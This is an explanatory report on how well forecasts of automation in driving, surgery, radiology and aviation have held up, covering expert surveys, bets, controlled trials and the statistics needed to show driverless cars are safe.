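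In China, two-seat aircraft already carry paying passengers with no pilot aboard, under a certificate from the country's regulator. Their operator sells sightseeing flights in two cities but does not yet offer commuter flights, according to Moran (2026) in *The flying taxi has been "five years away"*. A short trip over a chosen area is a much smaller operational design domain than a taxi network, and it lets the operator avoid bad weather and busy airspace.

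## Expert surveys and bets: forecasts stated as probabilities

Few of the people who forecast driverless cars, automated diagnosis or pilotless airliners said how confident they were, and many still don't. *Autonomous vehicles at scale will come within three years* (Ang, 2026) reports a typical example from Liu Xuan, a vice-president of the Chinese driverless-taxi company DeepRoute.ai. The headline names no country or number of cars, so people could argue in 2029 about whether the forecast had come true. Even if they agreed that it had failed, its Brier score could be 0.36 or 0.90, depending on whether Liu had been 60% or 95% sure.

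Someone who gives ten events a 60% chance each should expect about four of them not to happen, so one miss does not show that the forecaster was mistaken. It takes many forecasts to check whether a forecaster's probabilities match how often events occur.

Headlines are also a biased sample of what people believed. Suppose 100 engineers privately doubt that driverless taxis will arrive by 2020, and five executives publicly promise them. Newspapers print the five promises. Anyone who searches the archives in 2020 will find five wrong forecasts and may conclude that the experts were far too optimistic, although 100 of the 105 people were right. Brooks's chart of failed predictions shows how badly executives did, but not what other informed people expected. Surveys and tournaments reduce this bias because the organisers choose the people and the questions before anyone knows the outcome.

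### Frey and Osborne's probabilities

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford published the decade's best-known list of probabilities in *The Future of Employment* (2013). With a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict those labels from features of each job, such as how much dexterity or persuasion it needs, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations was automatable.

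"The Future of Employment" (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated an 89% chance that taxi drivers' jobs could be automated and a 79% chance for drivers of heavy trucks. Its estimates were 55% for commercial pilots outside the airlines, 18% for airline pilots, and 0.4% for physicians and surgeons, a category that included radiologists. Three years later, Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists.

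Frey and Osborne's probabilities are hard to score because they have no deadline. The jobs most at risk might be automatable in "perhaps a decade or two", they wrote, which could mean 2023 or 2033. They were also estimating whether computers could do a job, rather than whether employers would use them. The ranking has held up well so far. Driverless taxis are in regular service and driverless trucks are at an earlier stage, while airlines and hospitals still need their pilots and surgeons.

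### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey from May and June 2016 that gave firmer dates. The survey went to all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. The organisers told respondents to think about "feasibility, not adoption", so the answers are capability forecasts.

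Grace and colleagues asked about each job in two ways. Some respondents gave the number of years until machines had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do it better and more cheaply than people. Others gave the chance that this would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports the median answers for each method separately. For truck drivers, both methods gave a 50% chance within ten years. For surgeons, the first group gave a 50% chance within 30 years, while the second gave a 20% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 50. The wording of the question thus moved the date for surgeons by about two decades. Grace and colleagues combined the two sets of answers and published dates of 2027 for truck drivers and 2053 for surgeons.

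The ten-year forecasts came due in mid-2026. Aurora has hauled freight between two Texan cities with nobody responsible for driving, but that is a small part of what truck drivers do, so the forecast for trucks had probably not come true. Its 50% probability gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not it came true. The second group gave robot surgeons a 5% chance within ten years, which gets an excellent score of 0.0025. Forecasters could get that score just by believing that robot surgeons were a long way off, so it is weak evidence that 2053 is a good estimate.

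#### Levermore's score

The organisers also asked about 32 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to winning at poker, and gave each respondent four of them at random. Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, scored the median answers in early 2023, six and a half years after the survey. A task counted as feasible if a leading lab could achieve it within a year of trying. To allow for that year, he looked at forecasts for the first five and a half years and checked whether anyone had publicly achieved each task by the time he wrote.

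Levermore judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 tasks, and the researchers had expected about 9. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have worsened to 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both figures) if they had put every date 1.5 times further away, and to 0.29 if they had put every date 1.5 times closer. So as a group, they were neither clearly too optimistic nor clearly too pessimistic.

A score of 0.21 is only a modest success, however. Someone who gave every task the same 31% chance, the share Levermore judged met, would also have scored 0.21. That comparison is a little unfair to the researchers, because nobody knew the share in 2016. They did have some idea of which tasks would come first. When Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, though he reports only one shuffle.

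Levermore's method probably made the researchers look less accurate than they were. If they gave a task a 10% chance by year 5 and 50% by year 10, he used 10% for year 5.5 instead of estimating a value in between. He used 10% for six of the ten tasks he judged met, and those six account for about 70% of the total error.

He also warns that labs may have achieved some tasks without announcing it, and that his verdicts were partly subjective. He was 90% confident that the true number of tasks achieved was between 7 and 15. It is also unclear whether people who forecast well over five years also forecast well over thirty, which matters for the surgeons.

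#### The same tasks in 2026

By late 2026, several of Levermore's verdicts were out of date. The table shows five tasks he had marked as not yet met. The two columns of forecasts come from different respondents, so they do not always agree.

| Task | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within ten years | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 5.5 | 55% | Apparently not met |
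| Translate most texts as well as an untrained bilingual person | 7 | 50% | Met |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high marks | 7 | 25% | Met |
| Match the best students in the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest | 35 | 5% | Met |
| Routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals, and choose which to prove | 50 | 5% | Met for proofs; less clear for choosing them |

Researchers expected machines to fold laundry long before they produced original mathematics, but the mathematics came first. Several companies have shown robots folding clothes, but no public test seems to show one folding as fast as a shop employee. Even if a lab's robot has matched that speed since 2023, it did so later than the median forecast.

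AI's results in mathematics came decades earlier than forecast. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam paper, on which the best student scored 90. A year later Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, according to a blog post that month by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this statement, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, since the late 1970s. Humans had posed the question, so the proofs do not show that AI can choose good theorems for itself, but the median forecast for the whole task, including that choice, was 2066.

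If the theorem task counts as met, the 5% forecast scores 0.90, while the 55% forecast for laundry scores 0.30. Underestimating AI in mathematics was therefore the larger error. Five hand-picked tasks cannot represent all 32, but Levermore found a similar pattern in 2023, with progress faster than forecast in writing and coding and slower in robotics and game-playing. The researchers seem to have misjudged which kinds of work are hard to automate, since a general tendency to expect too much of AI would not produce that pattern. Driving and surgery both involve the physical skills that they thought would come sooner.

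### A forecasting tournament

*Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge* (Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde, 2018) describes a forecasting tournament that ran from July 2017 to August 2018. Nearly 1,600 amateur forecasters made about 12,000 forecasts on 17 questions, eight of them about self-driving cars. On six of those eight, the crowd was optimistic for at least the first half of the time the question was open.

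One question was whether GM would test a self-driving car in New York City before April 2018, with a backup driver allowed. GM held no such test. The crowd's forecast started too high, at 70%, largely because GM's announcements had sounded so committed. Forecasters corrected it within months, lowering it to about 35% in January and to zero by the deadline.

The crowd did worse on whether Waymo would open a driverless service to the public before July 2018. Its forecast began at about 75% and fell to 15%, partly because of worries about legal liability and public mistrust. In March 2018 the organisers ruled that the answer was yes. Their criteria allowed a service for selected riders, with an employee in the car but not in the driver's seat. The crowd's final forecast therefore scored 0.72. If the organisers had required a service that anyone could use with no employee aboard, the answer would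 have been no, and the same forecast would have scored 0.02.

Longer forecasts from crowds also leaned towards optimism. Anthony's *In what year will half of new cars sold in the US* (2017), a question on the website Metaculus about fully autonomous cars, closed in 2020 and shows an estimate of December 2031. For that estimate to be right, the share of new cars that don't need a driver would have to rise to half in the five years after 2026.

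### Christiano's bets

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, bet in early 2016 that driverless taxis would be available in ten American cities by July 2023. He offered even odds and made about a dozen such bets. In April 2016 he put the probability at 60%. He lowered it to between 50% and 60% in mid-2017 and below 50% by 2018.

Christiano lost the bets because Phoenix was the only city that clearly qualified in July 2023. His 60% forecast has a squared error of 0.36. The dozen bets do not make the error any worse, because they all depended on the same event. Looking back, he thought 30% to 40% would have been reasonable on the evidence he had in 2016, but 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours studying the field.

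In 2023 he made a new forecast, giving even odds that within two and a half years, by January 2026, a member of the public would be able to hail a driverless car in ten of the 50 largest American cities. According to New Market Pitch's *Autonomous vehicles*, Waymo reached ten metropolitan areas in February 2026, when it opened in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando.

Not all ten cities met Christiano's terms. Orlando is outside the top 50 by population within the city limits, but San Jose could take its place, since it is in the top 50 and Waymo's service around San Francisco extends there. San Antonio is a bigger problem, because Waymo did not let everyone there hail a car until 14 October. On a strict reading, the tenth city therefore probably qualified between February and October. That is one to nine months late, which is a good result for a forecast made two and a half years ahead,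 since half of all events should happen after a well-judged median date.

Christiano also made a forecast for a harder version, in which the service in each city had to cover more than half of commutes. His median was three and a half years, or January 2027. This looks likely to happen later, because Waymo's service areas are still small in some cities.

#### Were the experts really optimistic?

Christiano's account of 2016 conflicts with the usual story of wild overoptimism about driverless cars. Nearly everyone he talked to in technology companies and universities thought even a 50% probability was too high, and three people who worked on self-driving cars thought that figure was crazy, although Ford, Lyft and Musk made some of their boldest promises that same year.

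His evidence is limited because he was recalling conversations with only three engineers seven years earlier, and people who disagreed with him had more reason to discuss a bet. But the 2016 survey points the same way. Its median respondent gave machines a 10% chance of being able to drive trucks within five years and a 50% chance within ten, so the seven-year figure would have fallen in between, below Christiano's 60%. The survey asked about trucks rather than taxis, though, and only about feasibility. Shladover, the Berkeley engineer, was also publicly sceptical in 2016.

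Company executives could be optimistic in public while their engineers were doubtful in private. An executive who promises an early date may attract investors and recruits, whereas an engineer gains little by publishing doubts. Public forecasts therefore most likely did badly because many came from people with a reason to be bold. This is a reason to give less weight to companies' announcements, but not to assume that every specialist was too optimistic.

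### Bets and forecasts for 2030

In *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of the programmers' website Stack Overflow, announced a $10,000 bet with John Carmack, the programmer best known for the game *Doom*. Carmack bet that level 5 cars would be commercially available to passengers in major American cities by 1 January 2030, and Atwood bet that they would not. The loser will give the money to a charity of the winner's choice. Because the stakes are equal, the bet shows only that Carmack thought the chance was above 50% and Atwood thought it was below.

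They defined major cities as any of the ten most populous. The bet also requires level 5, which they took to mean that the car does all the driving in all conditions except natural disasters and emergencies. Waymo's cars are level 4, so Waymo could serve all ten cities with them by 2030 and Carmack would still lose, even though many passengers would say that self-driving cars had arrived.

The most useful current forecasts come from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) surveys 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, as well as the public and 60 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The Brier score works only for events that either happen or don't, so for many quantities the panel's members also give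 a low estimate, which they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high estimate, which they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. If they are well calibrated, about half of outcomes should land between the two.

The panel's driving question is what percentage of American ride-hailing trips will be in cars at level 4 or above in 2027 and 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the share was 0.27% in the last quarter of 2024. The median expert expected 20% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public 12%.

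In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Reynolds interviewed Dan Mayland, who helps run the panel. Mayland first checked the wording, including whether SAE International might redefine level 4 and whether companies other than Waymo would publish enough data to settle the question. He then assumed that the driverless share would roughly double each year from 0.27%, which gives 2.2% for 2027 after three doublings and 17.3% for 2030 after six. He also considered that he could be wrong if Tesla suddenly converted many existing cars into driverless taxis, or if an accident led regulators to slow everything down.

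The median expert was far more optimistic about 2027, at 7.3%. Mayland suspects the experts assumed rapid progress in AI would carry over to driverless cars and gave too little weight to the work of expanding from city to city.

As of late 2026, the evidence favours Mayland's figure for 2027. Waymo probably provides less than 1% of American ride-hailing trips. If it has five times as many cars by the end of 2027, as it plans, and each gives as many rides as now, its share will still be below 5%, and its average for the year will be lower. Other companies would have to grow extraordinarily fast to bring the total to 7.3%. The experts' forecast of 20% for 2030 is more plausible, since the driverless share would need to slightly more than double each year from 2026. However, Waymo's growth seems to have slowed since March.

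## Controlled tests: what the machines could do

Experiments measure what the machines could do under conditions the researchers chose, while surveys and bets record what people expected of them. If a robot failed even under those conditions, its unreliability would be enough to explain why no hospital was using it. If it succeeded, it might still have been too unreliable for harsher conditions, or something else might have kept it out of hospitals.

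Some tests resemble regular use much more closely than others. Surgical robots have stitched and cut animal tissue, while radiologists in Sweden have used breast-screening software in a trial with more than 100,000 women. Airline pilots have tried flying large jets alone, but only in simulators. The best evidence for cars comes from public roads rather than experiments.

### Robots that stitch and cut

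Peter Kim's team designed a robot called STAR to join two ends of cut intestine with a row of stitches, and tested it on pigs in 2016. Intestine shifts whenever the needle pulls on it, so the team put fluorescent markers on the tissue. STAR tracked the markers with a near-infrared camera and measured the tissue's shape in three dimensions with another camera. A program used data from both cameras to plan each stitch and changed the plan as the tissue moved. Surgeons opened the abdomen and supervised the robot.

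The team compared STAR with experienced surgeons who did the same job by hand or with a da Vinci robot. STAR spaced its stitches more evenly, and its joins withstood more pressure before they leaked. It was much slower than a surgeon sewing by hand.

By 2022 STAR could work through small incisions, which leave less room for cameras and tools. It generated several stitching plans, an operator chose one, and it then stitched the intestines of four pigs, which the researchers observed for a week. Its stitches were again more consistent than surgeons'. Both experiments showed that a robot could do one precise, repetitive part of an operation very well if people first did the cutting and marked the tissue.

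#### How SRT-H works

SRT-H, the robot that followed STAR at Johns Hopkins, needs no markers. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe its two parts, a planner and a controller, in *SRT-H*. (This Kim is Ji Woong Kim, not the surgeon Peter Kim.) The planner looks at the camera images and writes a short instruction in ordinary language. The controller uses the instruction and the images to move the instruments.

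At each step the planner produces a task instruction, a corrective instruction and a flag. If the operation is going well, the flag is off and the controller follows the task instruction. If a gripper has missed its target, the planner turns the flag on and the controller follows the corrective instruction instead, such as "move the left gripper closer to me". A surgeon can also give corrective instructions aloud.

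The controller learned by imitation. Training adjusted it until its movements matched those a person had made in similar situations. The team collected about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders, according to its project page, also titled *SRT-H* (2025). In some demonstrations, the person controlling the robot deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned the grippers and then showed how to recover.

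Recovering from errors matters because they accumulate. The team tested the robot on one phase of gallbladder removal, in which the surgeon clips and cuts the duct and artery attached to the gallbladder. Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig* counts 17 tasks in this phase. A robot that did each task correctly 99% of the time would get through all 17 without an error only 84% of the time. A robot that notices and corrects most of its errors can complete the phase much more often.

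SRT-H completed the phase without human help on all eight gallbladders in the test, none of which had appeared in its training. It made mistakes. In one case the clip applier moved to clip both tubes at once, and the planner redirected it to one. SRT-H also succeeded when the researchers changed its starting position or added dye that looked like blood, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*. Electronics360 reports that it took longer than a surgeon but achieved comparable results.

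Eight successes rule out only a high failure rate, and the organs were outside the body, where they do not bleed or move with the patient's breathing. The test also did not include separating the gallbladder from the liver, which surgeons have to do. Borgioli and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Dissection in Robotic Cholecystectomy*, built a different robot for that phase and also tested it on pig livers outside the body. Nobody seems to have combined the phases into a complete gallbladder removal.

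Robots that learn by imitation have since begun to operate on living animals. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, published in September 2026, reports a test on four live rabbits in a single day. A learned program completed the appendix removal in three of them, including burning through tissue with an electric instrument, but it controlled the robot for only 15 to 34 seconds per rabbit. In the fourth rabbit, one of the robot's arms was in an awkward position when the program was due to take over, and a separate safety system stopped the robot before the program could act.

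Technical reliability held back autonomous soft-tissue surgery throughout the period. The best robots could do only part of an operation, and only in animals, so faster approval could not have put them into hospitals.

### Software that reads scans

CheXNet, the pneumonia program that led Andrew Ng to ask whether radiologists should worry about their jobs, passed a much easier test than reading scans in a hospital. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, asked four radiologists to label a set of chest X-rays and compared the program with them. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged X-rays that really show the disease) with recall $R$ (the share of diseased X-rays that the reader flags):

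$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

On a scale where a perfect reader scores 1, CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. The team had no laboratory results to confirm who had pneumonia, so it scored each reader by agreement with the others. Both scores were low because the radiologists often disagreed. The radiologists also had to work from a single image, without the patient's history or earlier X-rays they would normally have.

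A year later John Zech and colleagues tested how well the same kind of network worked at other hospitals. They trained it on X-rays from two American hospital systems. They then scored how well it ranked patients with pneumonia above those without, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.93 on new images from the same two systems but 0.82 on images from a third system.

The network could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was far more common in one system's images than in the other's, so the network could improve its score in training by recognising the hospital instead of the disease. That shortcut was useless at hospitals outside the training data. A test on images from the same source as the training data cannot reveal this problem, however many images it includes.

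#### Computer-aided mammography

Radiologists had already been disappointed by software for reading mammograms (breast X-rays). The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection program in 1998. It marked suspicious spots for the radiologist to look at again, and in early tests it marked many cancers that radiologists had missed.

In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a study of 43 American clinics, seven of which had started using the software in regular practice. In those seven, biopsies rose by 20%, but radiologists did not find significantly more cancers. The share of healthy women called back for more tests rose from about 10% to 13%.

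The early tests measured whether the software could mark a cancer that was there. In a clinic, only four or five women in every 1,000 had cancer, so nearly all the marks were false alarms. A radiologist had to dismiss hundreds of false marks for every useful one, and sometimes ordered an unnecessary biopsy.

#### The Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested newer software, called Transpara, in Sweden's public screening programme. Researchers randomly assigned women to the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to one in which Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. In the second procedure, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*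 explains that the radiologists could also use the software's findings while reading.

An early analysis of the first 80,033 women checked that the new procedure was safe. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that it found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Radiologists wrongly called back 1.5% of women in each group. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports a wider gap in the full trial, 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women against 5.0. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do with the software.

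Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have harmed the patient. The final results therefore concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening. Finding more harmless cancers would not reduce the number of interval cancers. That number was 12% lower in the software group, but this could be due to chance. The trial met its goal of showing that the software did not make the number meaningfully worse. The share of all cancers caught by screening was also 6.7 percentage points higher with the software, and 98.5% of healthy women got a correct result in both groups.

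#### Why it worked this time

Transpara is a neural network trained on mammograms, whereas the older programs relied largely on features specified by engineers. Better accuracy is probably part of the explanation, but the MASAI trial also used the software differently. The older programs added marks for a radiologist to check on top of the usual reading, while MASAI used Transpara mainly to select which mammograms a second radiologist would read.

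Standard practice requires two readings per mammogram. Cutting that by 44% leaves an average of 1.12, so about 12% of mammograms must have had two readers. Even if the software had found no extra cancers, it would have saved nearly half the reading work. That saving is possible only where two radiologists normally read each mammogram, as European guidelines recommend (*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*), whereas American clinics usually use only one.

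Swedish radiologists also call back far fewer healthy women than the radiologists in Fenton's study did, so they may have been better at ignoring false alarms. Nobody has tried using the old software the way the Swedes used the new software, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the software and how much from the way it was used.

MASAI is by far the strongest of these tests because it measured what happened to patients when radiologists used the software in their ordinary work. But a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the trial cannot show that Transpara could work alone.

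*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in the MASAI trial with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers, though some of those may have been invisible when the women had their mammograms. Even so, the newer version was better mainly at finding cancers that radiologists were already finding.

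The evidence on the reliability of diagnostic software is therefore mixed. By the mid-2020s, software was good enough to take over most second readings of mammograms, but a program like CheXNet was not dependable enough to use at a new hospital without further checks.

### Flying alone in a simulator

Autopilots already flew the cruise, so an EASA-commissioned study of smaller crews, published in June 2025, examined whether one pilot, with a colleague asleep, would be as safe as two when something went wrong. The researchers reviewed earlier research, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. They then compared what one pilot and two pilots could do in situations such as smoke, engine failure and a sick passenger.

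#### Nine crews in an A350

Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, put nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. Each crew flew one scenario in which a passenger became steadily more ill and another in which two hydraulic systems failed in succession. The captain was always out of the cockpit when the trouble began, and the co-pilot had to decide when to call for help.

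All nine co-pilots carried out the emergency checklists for the hydraulic failure correctly, but they had more difficulty with decisions. In eight of the 18 flights, the co-pilot chose another airport before the captain was fully back on duty, and four of those choices changed once the captain was. One co-pilot headed for Lisbon although the runway could be used only with a strong tailwind, and realised the mistake while explaining the plan to the captain. Another switched off the autopilot by accident and noticed only because an alarm went off.

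With only nine crews, the experiment could identify hazards but not measure how often they would occur. It may also have made the task look easier than it is, because the captains were not woken from sleep and everyone knew that something would interrupt the flight. Several pilots also said that the A350's automation had helped them a lot and that an older Airbus would have been much harder to handle alone.

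#### Waking up to an engine fire

A person who has just woken up thinks less clearly for up to 35 minutes, an effect called sleep inertia. Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”* by letting the co-pilot sleep in the cockpit of an A320 simulator while the captain flew. They wanted ten crews but could recruit only five.

Two crews completed the planned two and a half hours with one pilot at the controls. The other three had to stop early when their destination airport closed, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. Their co-pilots had been awake for only about four minutes. These crews completed the urgent steps about as quickly as the two crews whose co-pilots had been awake for an hour. But one of their co-pilots did not feel fit to act, so the captain had to do both jobs.

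The captains were as much of a concern as the pilots who had been sleeping. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. One captain suggested that in an emergency the tired pilot at the controls might be a bigger problem than the one who had just woken up.

The fatigue may not have come from flying solo, however. The pilots had slept for less than four hours before arriving at three in the morning, and the researchers did not allow them coffee or food during the flight. The study also had no comparison flights on the same route with both pilots awake.

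#### Illness, air pressure and missing cross-checks

Records of real flights show more clearly what happens when a pilot falls ill. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American accident data from the 1980s. On charter and similar flights, 32 cases of pilot incapacitation led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. In 51 cases on scheduled airline flights, the other pilot landed safely every time.

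Pilots also collapse completely much less often than they become partially impaired. In the researchers' survey, pilots reported noticing a subtle problem in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. That figure probably includes ordinary tiredness, and it omits cases the pilots missed. Cameras and eye trackers can detect some signs, but a co-pilot can also notice sweating or odd decisions and ask a question.

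Software can take over some of the second pilot's cross-checks, such as spotting a setting that does not match an instruction, but the researchers found nothing that could check every decision. A pilot flying alone would have to check their own decisions and would risk making the same mistake twice.

Other hazards come from the resting pilot's absence. If a cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people can act sensibly for only 15 to 30 seconds. In that time, the resting pilot would have to wake up, understand what had happened and put on a mask. Toilet breaks are also a problem, because healthy pilots take one about every two hours on average, and the planned periods of flying alone lasted up to two and a half hours.

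Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody could yet show eMCO to be as safe as normal flights, but they did not estimate how many more accidents it would cause. They based their conclusion on more than the two small experiments. EASA had already said in January 2025 that cockpits would have to change first, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025).

Single-pilot operations would require much more. If the only pilot collapsed during take-off or landing, the aircraft would have to detect this almost immediately, then fly itself, choose an airport and land. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* concludes that the aircraft would in practice have to be capable of autonomous flight, with the pilot there mainly to make decisions in unexpected situations. Forecasting single-pilot airliners is therefore close to forecasting airliners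 that could fly without a pilot, which helps to explain why Embraer's dates were so inaccurate.

### Rare events, habits and years of use

A trial of ordinary length will miss rare but decisive events. Rutten and colleagues estimated that pilots aged 55 to 65 suffer sudden, complete incapacitation about once per million flight hours. An airline with 40 long-haul jets, each flying 5,000 hours a year, could go five years without a case. Researchers can stage such an event in a simulator, but only if they have thought of it, and the crew will expect some kind of trouble.

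People also behave differently once a machine is part of their routine. Pilots in the A350 experiment worried that on a real flight they would hesitate to wake the captain for something that might be trivial. The researchers could not reproduce that pressure in a simulator. Simons and Maher (2025) argue that data from today's long flights cannot predict how bored or alert a pilot will be when alone.

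Doctors may lose skills that the software makes less necessary. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. After the AI was introduced, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22% of patients, down from 28% before. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the drop. But a trial that compares doctors using AI with doctors who have never used it would not detect such a loss.

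Pilots raised a similar concern about training. New co-pilots learn by flying long hours beside experienced captains, and they would get fewer of those hours if one pilot flew alone while the other slept. Any effect on safety might take a decade to appear.

Software also changes before researchers can finish following patients. The MASAI researchers waited about two years after screening to count the interval cancers, and they would need many more years to learn whether fewer women died. By the time they published the final results, hospitals could already buy a newer version of the software.

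## Safety statistics: how much experience shows that a system is safe

The rarer a harm is, the more trouble-free experience it takes to show that a machine is safe. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. A car five times as deadly would still average about 18 million miles between deaths, so a developer could test it for years without noticing the higher risk. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show with reasonable certainty that they matched the human record. The same arithmetic applies to surgical operations and flights.

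### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet of cars causes deaths at a constant rate of $r$ per mile, and what happens in one mile does not affect the next. Over $n$ miles it will cause $rn$ deaths on average, and the chance that it causes none is

$$P(0) = e^{-rn}$$

To rule out a death rate of $r$ with 95% confidence, the fleet must drive so far without a death that cars with that rate would manage it only 5% of the time. Setting $e^{-rn} = 0.05$ gives

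$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

By the statistical rule of three, cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by the time Kalra and Paddock wrote.

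Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that autonomous cars were no deadlier than human drivers. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take data on about 96 deaths, because smaller counts vary too much by chance. Cars as safe as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that count. If the cars' death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, 5 billion miles would give a 50% chance of demonstrating an improvement, and 11 billion would give an 80% chance. For a 5% improvement, the distance rises to 215 billion miles.

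Large improvements are much easier to demonstrate. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and others for using a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The approximation barely affects the 11-billion-mile figure, because the cars would be involved in about 100 deaths over that distance, but it matters for a much safer car. An exact calculation gives a car that cuts deaths by 80% an 87% chance of proving safer than human drivers within 578 million miles.

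### Deaths in crashes involving Waymo

In September 2026 Waymo announced that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. The exact figure, 271.3 million, was just short of Kalra and Paddock's threshold. At the 2013 fatality rate, human driving would have resulted in about three deaths over that distance.

People have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. The law firm Hastings & Hastings' *waymo (AV) accident statistics* lists a crash in San Francisco on 19 January 2025, in which a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo. That September, in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo that was giving way to a pedestrian. Another car struck the rider less than a second later and drove off, according to Waymo's account in Boing Boing (2025). OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency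 Services in U.S. Cities* (2026), an incident database entry, also mentions a fatal collision, which may be one of these two or a third.

Waymo's cars are unlikely to have been in many crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Waymo reports 55 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction, which implies that its cars were in only three. It leaves out cases where it has not yet obtained the police report.

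Waymo does not appear to have caused either of the two known deaths, but they still count in this test, because the human death rate also includes crashes that were somebody else's fault. The condition of no deaths therefore fails. Kalra and Paddock also give a formula for tests in which some failures occur. For $k$ deaths, the required distance is the one at which a fleet with the human death rate would have a 5% chance of $k$ or fewer:

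$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \frac{e^{-rn}(rn)^i}{i!} = 0.05$$

| Deaths observed | Miles needed to rule out 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Waymo has had two deaths in 271 million miles, which is less than half the distance this test requires for that number of deaths. A fleet exactly as deadly as the average would have a 43% chance of two or fewer deaths over the same distance, so by this test Waymo's record is almost no evidence that its fleet is less deadly than average.

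The test is too strict on Waymo, however, because the national rate counts each death once, while a fatal crash between two cars goes on the record of both. It is fairer to compare Waymo with how often human drivers are involved in fatal crashes, whoever is to blame. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, counted 4,895 such involvements in about 222 billion miles in four urban areas where Waymo operates, excluding freeways.

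At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. The chance of their being in two or fewer would be about 6%, and in three or fewer about 15%, which is suggestive but short of 95% confidence. To reach 95%, Waymo would need about 285 million miles if there had been two fatal crashes and 351 million if there had been three. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* estimates that Waymo's cars probably drove more than 100 million miles in the seven months to mid-March 2026. At that pace they would pass both distances by the end of 2026, and the result would depend on whether anyone else had died. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistical comparison of deaths.

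Kalra and Paddock recommended adding other kinds of evidence, including simulation. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But simulating human crashes cannot reveal crashes that only a machine would cause.

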